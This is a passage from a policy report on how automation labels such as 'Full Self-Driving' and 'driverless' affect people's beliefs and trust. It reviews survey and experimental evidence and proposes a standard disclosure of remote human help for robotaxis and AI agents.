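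Later Chinese rules focus less on wording and more on how drivers learn about and use the systems. In August 2025, the regulators SAMR and MIIT published a draft, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025). It would require safety warnings in the car's app, on its screen and in its manual. It would also require a system that responds when drivers take their hands off the wheel or fall asleep. The mandatory standard that Xinhua describes takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for instructions and user training.

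A light can also act as a label. According to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026), the ministry sought comments in October 2026 on a lighting standard that would bar cars with only Level 2 assistance from displaying the small blue lights that signal automated driving. Displaying the lights on these cars could mislead pedestrians and other drivers, who don't see the car's manual.

### How the three approaches treat an uninformative label

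| | California | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The DMV, after a hearing before an administrative judge | Ministers choose the terms and authorise vehicles; criminal courts try offences | The industry ministry and the market regulator |
| What must the authority show? | The words would probably mislead a reasonable consumer | A business used a reserved term for an unauthorised vehicle, or its marketing was likely to confuse | The words imply that Level 2 assistance is automated driving, or the advertisement uses a term that officials have ruled out |
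| Can a true but uninformative label pass? | Yes, unless its ambiguity misleads | Yes, if the vehicle is authorised or the term is not reserved and does not confuse | Yes, but the company must separately explain the system's abilities and limits |

California's approach is the most flexible, since it can cover a word that no list includes. The same principle works outside transport, as when the SEC acted against Presto's claims to investors. But the approach is slow, and companies may not know in advance which words are unlawful. Lists are faster and more predictable, but they would probably face more resistance in the United States, where the constitution protects truthful advertising much more strongly than misleading advertising.

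Suppose a company advertises rides in a "driverless" Level 4 robotaxi. The car has no driver inside, but a remote employee drives it at low speed whenever it gets stuck. In California, the law that Tesla broke covers advertising by licensed car dealers, so it may not apply to advertisements for rides. If it did, the department would have to show that customers think "driverless" means nobody drives the car remotely. In Britain, the company could use the word once the government had authorised the vehicle. The rule on names in China's February guide wouldn't apply, because it covers only Level 2 systems. The company could probably keep the word in all three places without mentioning the remote employee in its advertisements.

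## How labels change beliefs, attention and trust

A label can change what people believe a machine can do, how closely they watch it, and whether they trust the company behind it. If an advertisement for "driverless" rides doesn't mention a remote employee, the omission matters little when customers already assume somebody can step in, and more when the word convinces them that nobody can. Beliefs, attention and trust don't always change together. A driver may know that a car needs watching and still look at a phone, and a rider may admire how a robotaxi drives but distrust the company that runs it.

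Researchers have studied beliefs much more than attention or trust. Most of their evidence concerns driver assistance systems.

### What people infer from a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The drivers heard the systems' names but not the car brands or any description.

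IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Because the names were assigned at random, the survey is good evidence that the name caused the difference in answers. But some drivers had presumably seen Tesla's advertising or news about its cars, and the survey can't separate the effect of those associations from that of the ordinary meaning of "autopilot". It also recorded opinions about driving, not how anyone drove.

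Names can make people too cautious as well as too confident. Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four systems, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. At most a third of drivers thought this was safe, fewer than thought it was safe with Autopilot, whose manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

A newer survey tested the word that Tesla added to its product's name. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 for the UK's Department for Transport in March 2025, and *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the results.

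| Answer | "Full Self-Driving" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12% | 4% |
| Some attention needed, to take over in some situations | 32% | 39% |
| Full attention needed (correct) | 33% | 36% |
| Don't know how much attention is needed | 23% | 21% |
| The driver can take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| The driver can use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |
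| The driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |

Adding "(Supervised)" to the name greatly reduced the most dangerous belief, that the car needs no attention, but most of the people it swayed seem to have shifted only to "some attention". That answer would be right for a Level 3 system, which alerts the driver when it needs help, but not for a Level 2 system. Under either name, 44% were wrong about how much attention the car needs. The wording that California accepted from Tesla therefore seems to make the misunderstanding milder but not much less common.

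The comparison is weakened because every respondent rated both names, always with the longer one second. Seeing both may have prompted them to look for a difference that a buyer who sees only one name would miss. But some people may have repeated their first answer, which would hide part of the effect.

An uninformative name doesn't solve the problem either. Only 26% were wrong about how much attention Ford's BlueCruise needs, but 47% didn't know and 27% answered correctly. Self-reported knowledge was also a poor guide to understanding. Among those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 59% were wrong about "Full Self-Driving", compared with 25% of those who weren't aware of such cars. Part of that gap probably exists because people who feel ignorant answer "don't know" more often.

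Careless reading does not explain all these errors. In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith documents a broad consensus among developers, including Tesla, and regulators that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. The 12% who thought "Full Self-Driving" needed no attention were wrong about the car, but their understanding of the term matches that consensus.

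### The same car under two names

Invented names have no reputation, so they avoid one problem with the telephone survey. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) used two such names in an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. The researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" and half about "DriveAssist". Both names referred to Super Cruise in the same Cadillac. The researchers had removed or covered the branding.

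Each driver learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. The AutonoDrive and DriveAssist versions contained the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive version emphasised what the system could do. Its booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its video's narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. The DriveAssist version emphasised the limitations and showed the driver's hands near the wheel.

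The participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them. About halfway, the system handed back control without advance warning.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system can't detect cars to the sides | 84% | 44% | Yes |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% | Yes |
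| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 77% | 88% | Yes |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | Yes |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% | No, when tested at four seconds |

All but two of the 90 participants had correctly answered that they must watch the road and be ready to take over. A label can therefore make people overestimate what a car can do even when they understand their own role. A driver who thinks the car will avoid a vehicle drifting in from the side may react too late even while watching the road.

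The experiment is stronger evidence than the surveys because it measured behaviour. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the name, since the photographs, the narrator's tone and the demonstrator's enthusiasm also changed. It supports the claim that a whole sales presentation can change beliefs and how people hold themselves at the wheel. It is not known whether "AutonoDrive" on the boot lid would do so by itself.

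How people learned about the system also made a large difference. Participants who had seen a demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched a video. That 30-percentage-point gap is nearly twice the one between the two versions of the branding. A demonstration drive with a salesperson could cancel the effect of the system's name, whether that effect is good or bad.

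The evidence for a delay in retaking the wheel is weaker than the foundation's publicity suggested. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), lists the AutonoDrive group's slow responses as a finding. In the full report, Singer and Jenness tested the difference at a threshold of four seconds and found no significant effect (p = 0.22). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The analysis included only 76 people, so the 23% and 6% probably represent about nine people and two.

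### Do people watch less closely?

Where drivers put their hands and feet is only indirect evidence of attention. Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel, so a driver who did so may still have been watching the road. Singer and Jenness didn't report where drivers looked, and the car warned anyone who looked away for several seconds.

In a 2018 German simulator study that Singer and Jenness summarise, Körber, Baseler and Bengler introduced people to a Level 3 car with material designed either to raise or to lower their trust in it. Those given the trust-raising material spent more time looking at another task. They were also less likely to intervene when the automation's safety was questionable, slower to respond when it urgently handed over control, and more likely to crash.

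This study is the best support for the claim that a description can reduce attention. But the researchers varied a whole introduction, so it doesn't show that changing one word would have the same effect. Level 3 drivers are also allowed to look away, so the slower responses are more worrying than the glances.

Experience can weaken the effect of even a careful description. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high. After about 35 minutes on the road, 62% did. They seem to have generalised from the car's good performance, although they hadn't learned about sharp curves on the drive. Singer and Jenness also describe a study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control (a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front) on ten drives over two months. They tended to forget limitations they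 had read about but never encountered.

Many drivers who took part in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said their confidence grew with repeated use, and one thought the system was "much better than me driving, honestly". Another felt nervous when switching back to manual driving. These personal accounts have no comparison group, but they suggest that a label has most influence before someone has used the product, and that its warnings may need repeating afterwards.

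### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

A newer experiment found that calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) randomly assigned 478 people online to read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The participants then judged three imagined situations involving AI in cars and answered eight questions about whether they would accept the technology.

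The label did not significantly affect how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, or how confident they felt about driving with it. It also didn't change their overall acceptance of the AI or their intention to use it. Readers of the "trustworthy" text were somewhat more likely to think such AI would be easy to learn and that it cares about people's well-being.

Even these two results are fragile. Eight tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The result for ease of use barely passed the threshold. The result for caring was stronger, but participants had read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some may have repeated that phrase. The experiment measured opinions, and neither adjective described a human's role, so it gives no reason to think that "supervised"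 and "unsupervised" would be equally interchangeable.

*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports an experiment in which viewers watched robot videos and judged whether a person was operating the robot remotely. Some viewers saw a disclosure explaining elements of each demonstration, and others saw none. The disclosure raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points overall.

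All of the improvement came from videos in which a person was operating the robot, where the effect was 6.2 points larger than on the other videos. If viewers judged equal numbers of each kind, their accuracy rose by about six points on remotely operated robots and hardly changed on autonomous ones. Disclosure therefore helped people notice hidden human work without making them suspicious of autonomous robots.

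This result is evidence that the notice made viewers' beliefs more accurate, but only slightly, with about six more correct answers per 100 judgements about remotely operated robots. Some viewers may already have known the answer, while others may have ignored the notice or not understood it. A company can't assume that its customers know a fact because it has published it. The result also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people would trust the robot's maker more or buy a different robot.

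### When hidden help becomes known

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate about the company's assistants in the Philippines, and Senator Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable". Afterwards, three people contacted Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, with what he describes as "gotcha" satisfaction, as though Waymo had confessed to something shameful. Miller points out that Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, but he also criticises the company and its industry for preferring not to draw attention to it.

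At the hearing, Peña declined to say how many remote assistants there were. Futurism, a technology news site, blamed the lack of detail for online conspiracy theories that Waymo's cars weren't autonomous at all. Waymo later gave a figure of about 70 and said roughly half were in the Philippines. Futurism welcomed this as "a refreshing instance of transparency", though an incomplete one.

These reactions are anecdotes, and no survey seems to have measured the same people's trust in Waymo before and after the testimony. The news may have damaged trust, and the later figures may have repaired some of it, but both claims are conjecture.

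Whether lower trust would have been more accurate depends on what people concluded.

| What someone might have concluded | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| People sometimes help the cars | Well: Waymo says so itself |
| Workers in the Philippines drive the cars | Poorly: Waymo says they only advise, and no known crash report describes one driving |
| The cars depend on people most of the time | Poorly for continuous help, since 70 people can't drive thousands of cars; Waymo hasn't published how often they need advice |
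| Waymo hid the help | Partly: it had explained the system in 2024, but not how many people were involved or where |

Riders might have told a pollster that they trusted Waymo less either because they had rightly stopped believing that nobody could influence the car, or because they had wrongly come to believe that someone in Manila was steering it.

How much confidence people should lose when they learn that humans are involved also depends on how much of the work those humans do. Presto's investors had good reason to lose nearly all their confidence in its claims of automation when they learned that workers were typing in orders. Waymo's assistants do a far smaller share of the work, but without an intervention rate, nobody outside the company can judge how much confidence in the software a well-informed rider should lose.

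Beggiato and Krems (2013), as described by Singer and Jenness, came closest to testing how people react when they discover that a system's abilities were exaggerated. They gave each of 51 people a description of adaptive cruise control that was accurate, left out possible problems, or added problems that didn't exist. The participants then used the same system on three simulated drives over six weeks.

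Beliefs about what the system could do became more accurate in all three groups, but trust didn't converge in the same way. The people who had read the overstated description started with high trust, lost some of it on each drive, and ended with less than anyone else. Their initial loss of trust was justified, because they were discovering real limitations. But they ended up trusting the same system less than the group that had known about those limitations from the start. If the informed group's trust was about right, the group that read the overstated description had overcorrected.

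This suggests that a company may lose more by letting customers discover a limitation than by telling them in advance. The evidence about hidden workers is only indirect, because nobody in the simulator learned that a person had been helping. The researchers also measured trust in the system rather than in the company, and people who discover hidden staff may be angrier with the company than with its software.

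Disclosing human involvement can also reassure people. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) expressed more trust in robotaxis that had started in limited areas with safety operators before opening fully to the public. They saw the operators as a sign of careful testing. These are people's own explanations, so they don't prove that the operators caused the trust, but they do suggest that customers don't always see human help as an admission of failure.

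A machine's behavior can also move people's ratings of its ability and its honesty in opposite directions. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed something over either directly or with playful trickery, like an ice cream seller who keeps snatching the cone away. The trickery slightly raised ratings of the robot's competence but sharply lowered ratings of its reliability and transparency. The study is a poor model for a concealed workforce because people could see the joke. It is still a reason to ask about ability and honesty separately, since a single question about "trust" could miss both changes.

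### What the polls measure

Two surveys cited by the California State Assembly show that many people are wary of driverless cars. In a 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter safety laws, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with them. A survey by SafeTREC, a road safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found that 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted self-driving cars, as did 47% of other drivers and 72.5% of riders.

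Neither survey compared labels, so neither can show whether the word "driverless" changed people's trust. The two headline figures also measure different attitudes. A cyclist can trust a robotaxi to stop at a red light and still be concerned about what happens when its software fails.

The figure may be higher among riders because a smooth trip increases trust, or because people who already trust the cars are more likely to book them. Both are probably true to some extent, but a single survey can't separate them. The advocacy group also found that 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. This result reflects how people expect they would feel, and the group itself wants such requirements.

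### More trust and better-founded trust

Trust that matches what the machine and its staff can do is a safer aim than the greater trust companies naturally want. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* draws the usual distinction between too little trust, which may lead people to reject a useful system, and too much, which may lead them to rely on it when they shouldn't.

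Suppose 50 of 100 riders know what a robotaxi's remote staff can do. After reading a short notice, 80 know, but the number willing to ride falls from 70 to 60. A company that measured only willingness to ride would call the notice a failure. To find out whether riders had misunderstood the notice, it would have to ask the ten who changed their minds for their reasons. They may have made an informed choice because they object to strangers seeing the camera images, or they may wrongly think the notice describes remote driving.

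No published experiment seems to have tested this with robotaxi labels. Researchers could randomly assign riders to see the same service described as "driverless", as driverless with remote staff who respond to the car's requests for guidance, or as driverless with remote staff who can also drive it slowly. They could ask each rider before and after seeing the description what the staff do, whether the car is safe and whether the company is honest, then check the factual answers against the company's records.

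Software agents need a different test, because their users often have to supervise them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), about students who used a general-purpose AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user must judge whether it should have acted as well as whether the result is correct. Calling an agent "autonomous" might alert users to the risk of unwanted actions or persuade them that they needn't check. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent different labels, planting a harmless mistake in its work and counting how many users catch it.

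Studies of autonomy labels would also have to follow people beyond the first session, because experienced users of Claude Code rely on automatic approval more often than new users do, even though the product has the same name for both groups.

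## What a standard disclosure should contain

Researchers can't test a better description of a machine's human support until someone decides which facts to include. The disclosure proposed here has eight fields. No company or regulator uses it, although existing rules and bills cover parts of it.

### Eight fields and the misreadings they prevent

| Field | What the company would report | Mistaken reading it prevents |
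|---|---|---|
| People's powers | Everything people may see and do during operation, including powers they have never used | "Remote assistance" never includes driving |
| Who starts contact | The machine, the customer, a member of staff, or any of them | "Monitored" means that someone is watching the road |
| People on duty per operating machine | The average, and the figure for the busiest hour | The whole fleet is in service, or the whole workforce is on shift |
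| Interventions per unit of work | Approvals, changes and replacements separately, with the number of requests beside them | A company that counts only its rarest kind of help needs the least help |
| Response time | The median, and the time that the slowest 1% exceeded | A fast connection means a fast answer |
| No answer | What the machine does, and how long it waits first | The machine is dangerous without an answer, or a stopped machine is always harmless |
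| Staff location and qualifications | Countries, licences, and training for each role | Staff abroad must be driving, or all staff hold a local licence |
| Period covered | Start date, end date and software versions | An old figure describes today's service |

The definition of intervention allows three kinds, since a person can approve what the machine was about to do, change it, or do the work instead. In the earlier hypothetical example, 100 robotaxis drove 20,000 miles in a day. The company would report 50 requests, six approvals, four changes and 0.1 remote drives per 1,000 miles. It could no longer advertise only the remote-drive rate. Repeated requests about the same obstacle would count as one.

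A disclosure should measure response time from when the machine sends a request to when it receives an answer. Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from its cars to its staff and 80 milliseconds to travel back, but neither figure includes the time a person needs to look at the scene and reply.

The response time would exclude requests that the software resolves by itself, but it must include those that time out before anyone answers. Suppose 200 cars need help. Staff answer 190 of them within ten seconds, and the other ten wait five minutes and then pull over. If the company leaves out those ten, its slowest reported response will be ten seconds or less, although one car in 20 waited five minutes and got no answer.

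A long reporting period can also hide a few hours of slow responses. In the earlier illustration of the San Francisco blackout, 11,200 requests reached Waymo's staff during the four-hour surge. That is about 6% of the week's requests but 0.5% of a quarter's, so a quarterly figure for the slowest 1% could miss all of them. Companies should also report response times for the hour with the most requests per person on duty.

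The third field would require a company to disclose its ratio of remote workers to vehicles, without setting a minimum. California's lawmakers showed how hard it is to choose one. An analysis from the California Legislature describes an amendment that would have loosened the proposed minimum from one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles to one for every five. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* lists the original ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". That criticism is fair as long as nobody outside the companies knows how long cars wait at different staffing levels. Published ratios and response times would give lawmakers some basis for setting a minimum or deciding that they don't need one.

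### Filling it in for Waymo

Waymo has published more than most of its competitors. The entries below come mainly from its letter of 17 February 2026, which Markey released in the same file as Interiano's reply for Aurora.

| Field | Waymo's public information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People's powers | Answer questions and suggest paths; a senior US team can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph | Filled |
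| Who starts contact | The car | Filled |
| People per operating car, average | About 70 people on duty; no figure for cars in service | Half blank |
| People per operating car, busiest hour | None | Blank |
| Requests per 1,000 miles | "Materially reduced" over time, but no number | Blank |
| Approvals per 1,000 miles | None | Blank |
| Changes per 1,000 miles | None | Blank |
| Remote drives per 1,000 miles | Zero | Filled |
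| Response time, median | An average of "a matter of seconds" | Half blank |
| Response time, slowest 1% | None | Blank |
| No answer | The car can carry on and find a place to pull over; no time limit | Half blank |
| Location and qualifications | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines; a local driving licence, a clean record, a test for each type of request, and recertification every six months | Filled |
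| Period covered | The date of the letter, but no start or end date | Half blank |

Waymo has described its staff's roles, locations and training quite fully. Most of the missing details are numbers that vary with the time of day, and Waymo has at least some of them. In its letter, it mentions "detailed internal metrics" on how often requests occur, by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing. It also measures how long its assistants take to handle each request.

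Other companies could fill in much of the form too. Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect to a car and resolve its request. May Mobility regularly searches a database of its remote interactions for signs of poor performance. These companies would have to agree on definitions, but they already collect some of the data.

A description of the design isn't enough for the entry on unanswered requests. Waymo's cars can pull over by themselves, yet during the blackout some waited at dark intersections for a reply. A passenger or fire chief would want to know how long a car may wait in the road before it tries something else.

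### Two software agents

The two products in the next table and their numbers are invented. The first answers customers' messages for an online shop and handled 300,000 conversations in October. The second is a coding agent that a software company sells to other businesses.

| Field | Customer service agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| People's powers | Shop staff can read chats, correct draft replies, approve refunds over $100 and take over | The user can approve, correct, interrupt and finish the work; the seller's staff can't act during a task but may read flagged sessions later |
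| Who starts contact | The agent or the customer | The agent, at fixed steps or when unsure; the user, at any time |
| People on duty per operating machine | One per 10 open chats; one per 25 in the busiest hour | No seller's staff; each user makes 18 decisions an hour on average and 70 in the busiest hour |
| Interventions | Per 1,000 chats: 40 approvals, 25 corrections, 60 takeovers | Per 100 tasks, asking first: 640 approvals, 110 changes, 9 finished by the user. In automatic mode: 45, 120 and 10 |
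| Response time | Median 40 seconds; slowest 1% over 12 minutes | Depends on the user |
| No answer | After 15 minutes the chat becomes an email; no refund goes out | The agent pauses, and saves its work after 24 hours |
| Location and qualifications | Ireland and the Philippines; two weeks' training on refunds | The user should be able to read the code that the agent changes |
| Period covered | October 2026, one software version | July to September 2026, two versions reported separately |

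Four fields need little adaptation: people's powers, who starts contact, what happens if no one answers, and the period covered. Companies need to count interventions per chat or task, for example, instead of per mile. Tasks vary in size much more than miles do, so a coding company should group them by how long they would take a person, as OpenAI does for its research agents.

The ratio of people to machines changes more. A chat agent has no fixed number of machines, but the shop can count open conversations instead. For the coding agent, a ratio of people to agents means little, so the entry gives the number of decisions each user makes per hour.

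Response time doesn't apply to the coding agent. If the slowest 1% of users' answers took nine hours, those users had probably gone to bed. The seller can only report how long the agent waits for an answer and confirm that it never treats silence as approval.

Reporting each type of intervention separately also limits what the shop can claim. Otherwise, it could advertise that its agent handles 94% of chats "without a human", because people take over only 60 in every 1,000. But if every approval and correction happened in a different chat, people contributed to 12.5% of chats, and the agent handled 87.5% alone. Under the same rules, Presto would have reported 100 replacements for every 100 orders for the first version of its own technology, whatever the restaurants' staff did.

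The coding agent's disclosure has to cover the roles of both the user and the seller's staff. A buyer who reads only about the user's role can't tell whether the seller's staff are also correcting the results. If the staff have no part in the work, the seller should write "none" for their role.

### How existing proposals compare

| Proposal | Status | Information about human help | Frequency of help |
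|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety case | In force since April 2026 | Triggers, response times, data shared, delay, training | Not on the list |
| AV Safety Data Act | Bill in Congress | Company interventions when a vehicle gets stuck, and the seconds until each one | Only for stoppages |
| Markey's remote operator bill | Promised | Location, delay, qualifications and reporting | Unknown |
| Industry best practice of 2023 | Voluntary | Definitions, training and response to a request | No common rate has followed |
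| Autonomy certificates | Academic proposal | The highest level at which an agent may work without its user | Not reported |

Among the rules already in force, California's is the closest to the proposed template. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case for a driverless car to describe what triggers remote help, what data the remote assistant sees, and the average and maximum delay. The company must also explain how it tested that its operations remain robust at those delays. Requiring this explanation is better than requiring the delay figures alone, because the same delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance.

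But a maximum can result from one rare phone network failure, so it may be a poor measure of ordinary service. The rule also leaves "response times" undefined. A company submits the safety case to the department and could satisfy this part of it without disclosing how often anyone helps.

California's new law on self-driving cars will provide some further data. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, lists additional reporting on how quickly companies respond to incidents. That reporting would help document cases where cars block a fire engine, but not the everyday advice people give to keep a car moving.

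The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act on 29 January, six months after Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a version in the House. Neither version appears to have become law. The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) would require monthly reports on miles, certain injuries and "unplanned stoppage" events, and make the data public in machine-readable form.

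The bill's definition of a stoppage is much wider than California's definition of an immobilization. It includes a car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue without a remote operator's assistance, even if nobody has to drive or fetch it. It also includes cars that interfere with public transport or first responders. Many of the 1,500 or so blackout stops that California's rule would not cover could therefore count as stoppages under the bill. For each stoppage, a company would report any intervention and how many seconds passed before it.

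Even so, the bill would leave out help given to a car that keeps moving, as in the school bus case. Adding total interventions by type to the same monthly report would fill much of this gap, since the bill already requires the mileage for calculating a rate.

Senator Edward J. Markey's other bill might require companies to report how often their staff step in. When his office released its findings on remote assistance, it announced that he would "soon" introduce legislation on where remote operators work, their qualifications, delay and "robust reporting requirements". He doesn't appear to have introduced it by early December 2026, so it isn't yet clear whether those requirements would cover how often staff step in.

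The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published the industry's best practice for remote assistance in 2023. According to Interiano, it defines remote assistance and gives guidance on training and on responding to a car's request. It has helped distinguish assistance from driving, but it evidently didn't settle how to count assistance, because May Mobility still argued in 2026 that no standard made the companies' rates comparable.

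Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests and issue a digital certificate that other developers, and even other agents, could read. If a new tool or environment invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to renew it.

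A certificate would show a business when an agent is supposed to stop and ask, but not whether users read the requests. The approver might not even be human, because Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible "user". Their test would also miss workers hidden behind the product, because it measures only the help an agent requests from its user. To detect them, an evaluator would have to cut the agent off from the developer's staff and see whether it still worked.

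### Trade secrets and security

Waymo's trade-secret objection also covers its growth plans and customer service operations. Some of this is plausible, because data on requests by city and hour could show which new market is going badly or where the company is adding capacity before an expansion.

A national total for each quarter reveals much less, because it leaves out the streets, the types of obstacle and the methods for dealing with them. Waymo and Zoox also already let the federal regulator publish their own descriptions of their crashes, which give far more detail about particular events than a quarterly rate could.

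Nuro's main concern was that publishing specific details of its technology, operations and data management could create security vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to withhold network designs, login procedures and the addresses of operations centres, but the template requires none of these.

The busiest-hour figures are a harder case because someone who wanted to paralyse a fleet by blocking many cars at once would find it useful to know how many requests the staff can handle in each city. A national figure would add little to Waymo's disclosure that it has 70 assistants, so only the local figures need protection. Describing what a vehicle does when a request goes unanswered also adds little risk, because Aurora, Motional, Waymo and Zoox have already told the public that their vehicles can stop safely or pull over when they lose contact.

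### Different roads and fewer questions

If companies reported how often staff change a car's plan on each type of road, the breakdown would answer part of May Mobility's objection that rates aren't comparable.

| | Freeway changes per 1,000 miles | City changes per 1,000 miles | Share of miles on freeways | Overall changes per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 20 | 90% | 2.9 |
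| Company B | 0.8 | 16 | 10% | 14.5 |

Company B needs less help on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is five times as high because it drives mostly in cities. The AV Safety Data Act would divide miles by road type, county, software version and whether anyone was in the car. Companies could divide interventions the same way.

Some differences would remain, such as weather and how cautious each company makes its software, so a regulator should avoid publishing a league table.

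A more serious danger is that companies would improve their published rates by making their machines ask for help less often. Reporting each type of intervention separately reduces that temptation. If the most prominent figure counts only changes and replacements, an unnecessary question that ends in "yes, go ahead" doesn't hurt the company's reputation. The company might instead disguise changes as approvals, for instance by having the car offer three routes and counting the assistant's choice as an approval. The rules should count a choice between routes as a change.

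Pairing the request rate with safety outcomes helps more. Suppose a company adjusts its software and requests fall from 50 to 25 per 1,000 miles, while stops of more than two minutes in a traffic lane rise from three to five per 10,000 miles over the same period. Someone who saw only the request rate would think the service had improved, but a regulator who saw both figures would ask whether the cars had stopped requesting help that they needed.

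Crashes alone are too rare in a small fleet to show whether its rate of serious errors has changed. Suppose the rate of one kind of serious error rose from 1 to 1.5 per million miles. Waymo, which drives about 52 million miles a quarter, would expect its quarterly count to rise from 52 to 78, which is unlikely to be chance. A company that drives one million miles a quarter would expect one or two errors either way, so it would also need to report more common events, such as long stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency crews. For a coding agent, the equivalent outcomes might be reverted changes and bugs that users find later.

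The share of wrong answers from staff, and how often the machine acted on them, belong beside the rate as well.

### Bands, confidential reports and audits

A company that won't publish an exact rate could publish a range. Suppose the bands for answered requests per 1,000 miles are 3 to 10, 10 to 30, 30 to 100 and 100 to 300. The earlier illustrations of Waymo's staffing allowed anything from about 3.5 to 176 sessions per 1,000 miles, a fiftyfold range. Disclosing a single band would narrow that to roughly threefold, enough to distinguish occasional help from constant help.

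Bands are poor at showing change. A company could cut its rate from 95 to 35 and stay in the same band, while another could reach a better band by going from 31 to 29. Bands make most sense for small fleets, where one unusual day can distort an exact figure, and as a temporary step for companies that have never published anything.

The companies are more open to confidential reporting. Aurora offered Markey a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, Tesla suggested discussing "alternative means" through appropriate channels, and Waymo objected in particular to putting the data in a letter that might become public. A regulator could receive figures by city and hour that would be unwise to publish. But riders would have to trust the regulator to look at the figures, and other authorities might still lack the data, as San Francisco's transport agency did after the blackout. Any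 confidential report should therefore also go to the cities where the cars run.

An audit can make either kind of report more believable. Waymo's description of its 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD doesn't mention checking an intervention rate. An auditor could check one with fairly little work, since Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility all log their staff's actions. If the auditor replays 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds that the company classified every one correctly, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

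That sample would provide little evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, so the auditor should also examine every session linked to a crash, a traffic violation or a blocked emergency vehicle. The auditor may not be independent if the company chooses and pays it. A regulator could instead assign one at random from an approved list.

None of these methods replaces the others. Under the proposal, large fleets would publish exact quarterly totals by type, small fleets could publish ranges, and regulators would receive the local and hourly figures in confidence. Auditors would check both the published and confidential figures, and would repeat their checks after any major software change, much as an autonomy certificate would need renewal.

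### A short label and a longer report

Few people will read eight fields before a taxi ride. The public label should answer what a customer most needs to know, in a few sentences on the booking screen or the product page, with a link to the full public figures. Here are examples for Waymo and the two invented agents:

- Robotaxi: "Nobody drives this car from inside or remotely. Staff in the US and the Philippines can answer its questions and suggest a path. They changed its plan on [blank] of every 100 rides last quarter. If nobody answers, it may wait or pull over."
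- Customer service agent: "Software writes these replies. Our staff can read your messages, and they take over about 6 in 100 chats. You can ask for a person at any time. Half of customers wait 40 seconds or less."
- Coding agent: "You are responsible for checking this agent's work. Our staff do not check it. In automatic mode it can change files without asking you."

The robotaxi label can't be finished until Waymo publishes a number. The label's first sentence would also need a qualification if Waymo began using the 2 mph tool with passengers on board. A Tesla robotaxi would need a different sentence, because Tesla's staff may drive the car at up to 10 mph.

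The labels leave out the ratio of people to machines because customers could easily take "one person for every 43 cars" to mean that someone is watching 43 screens. The chance of needing help and the wait for an answer also matter more to them. The ratio belongs in the full public figures, next to the response times.

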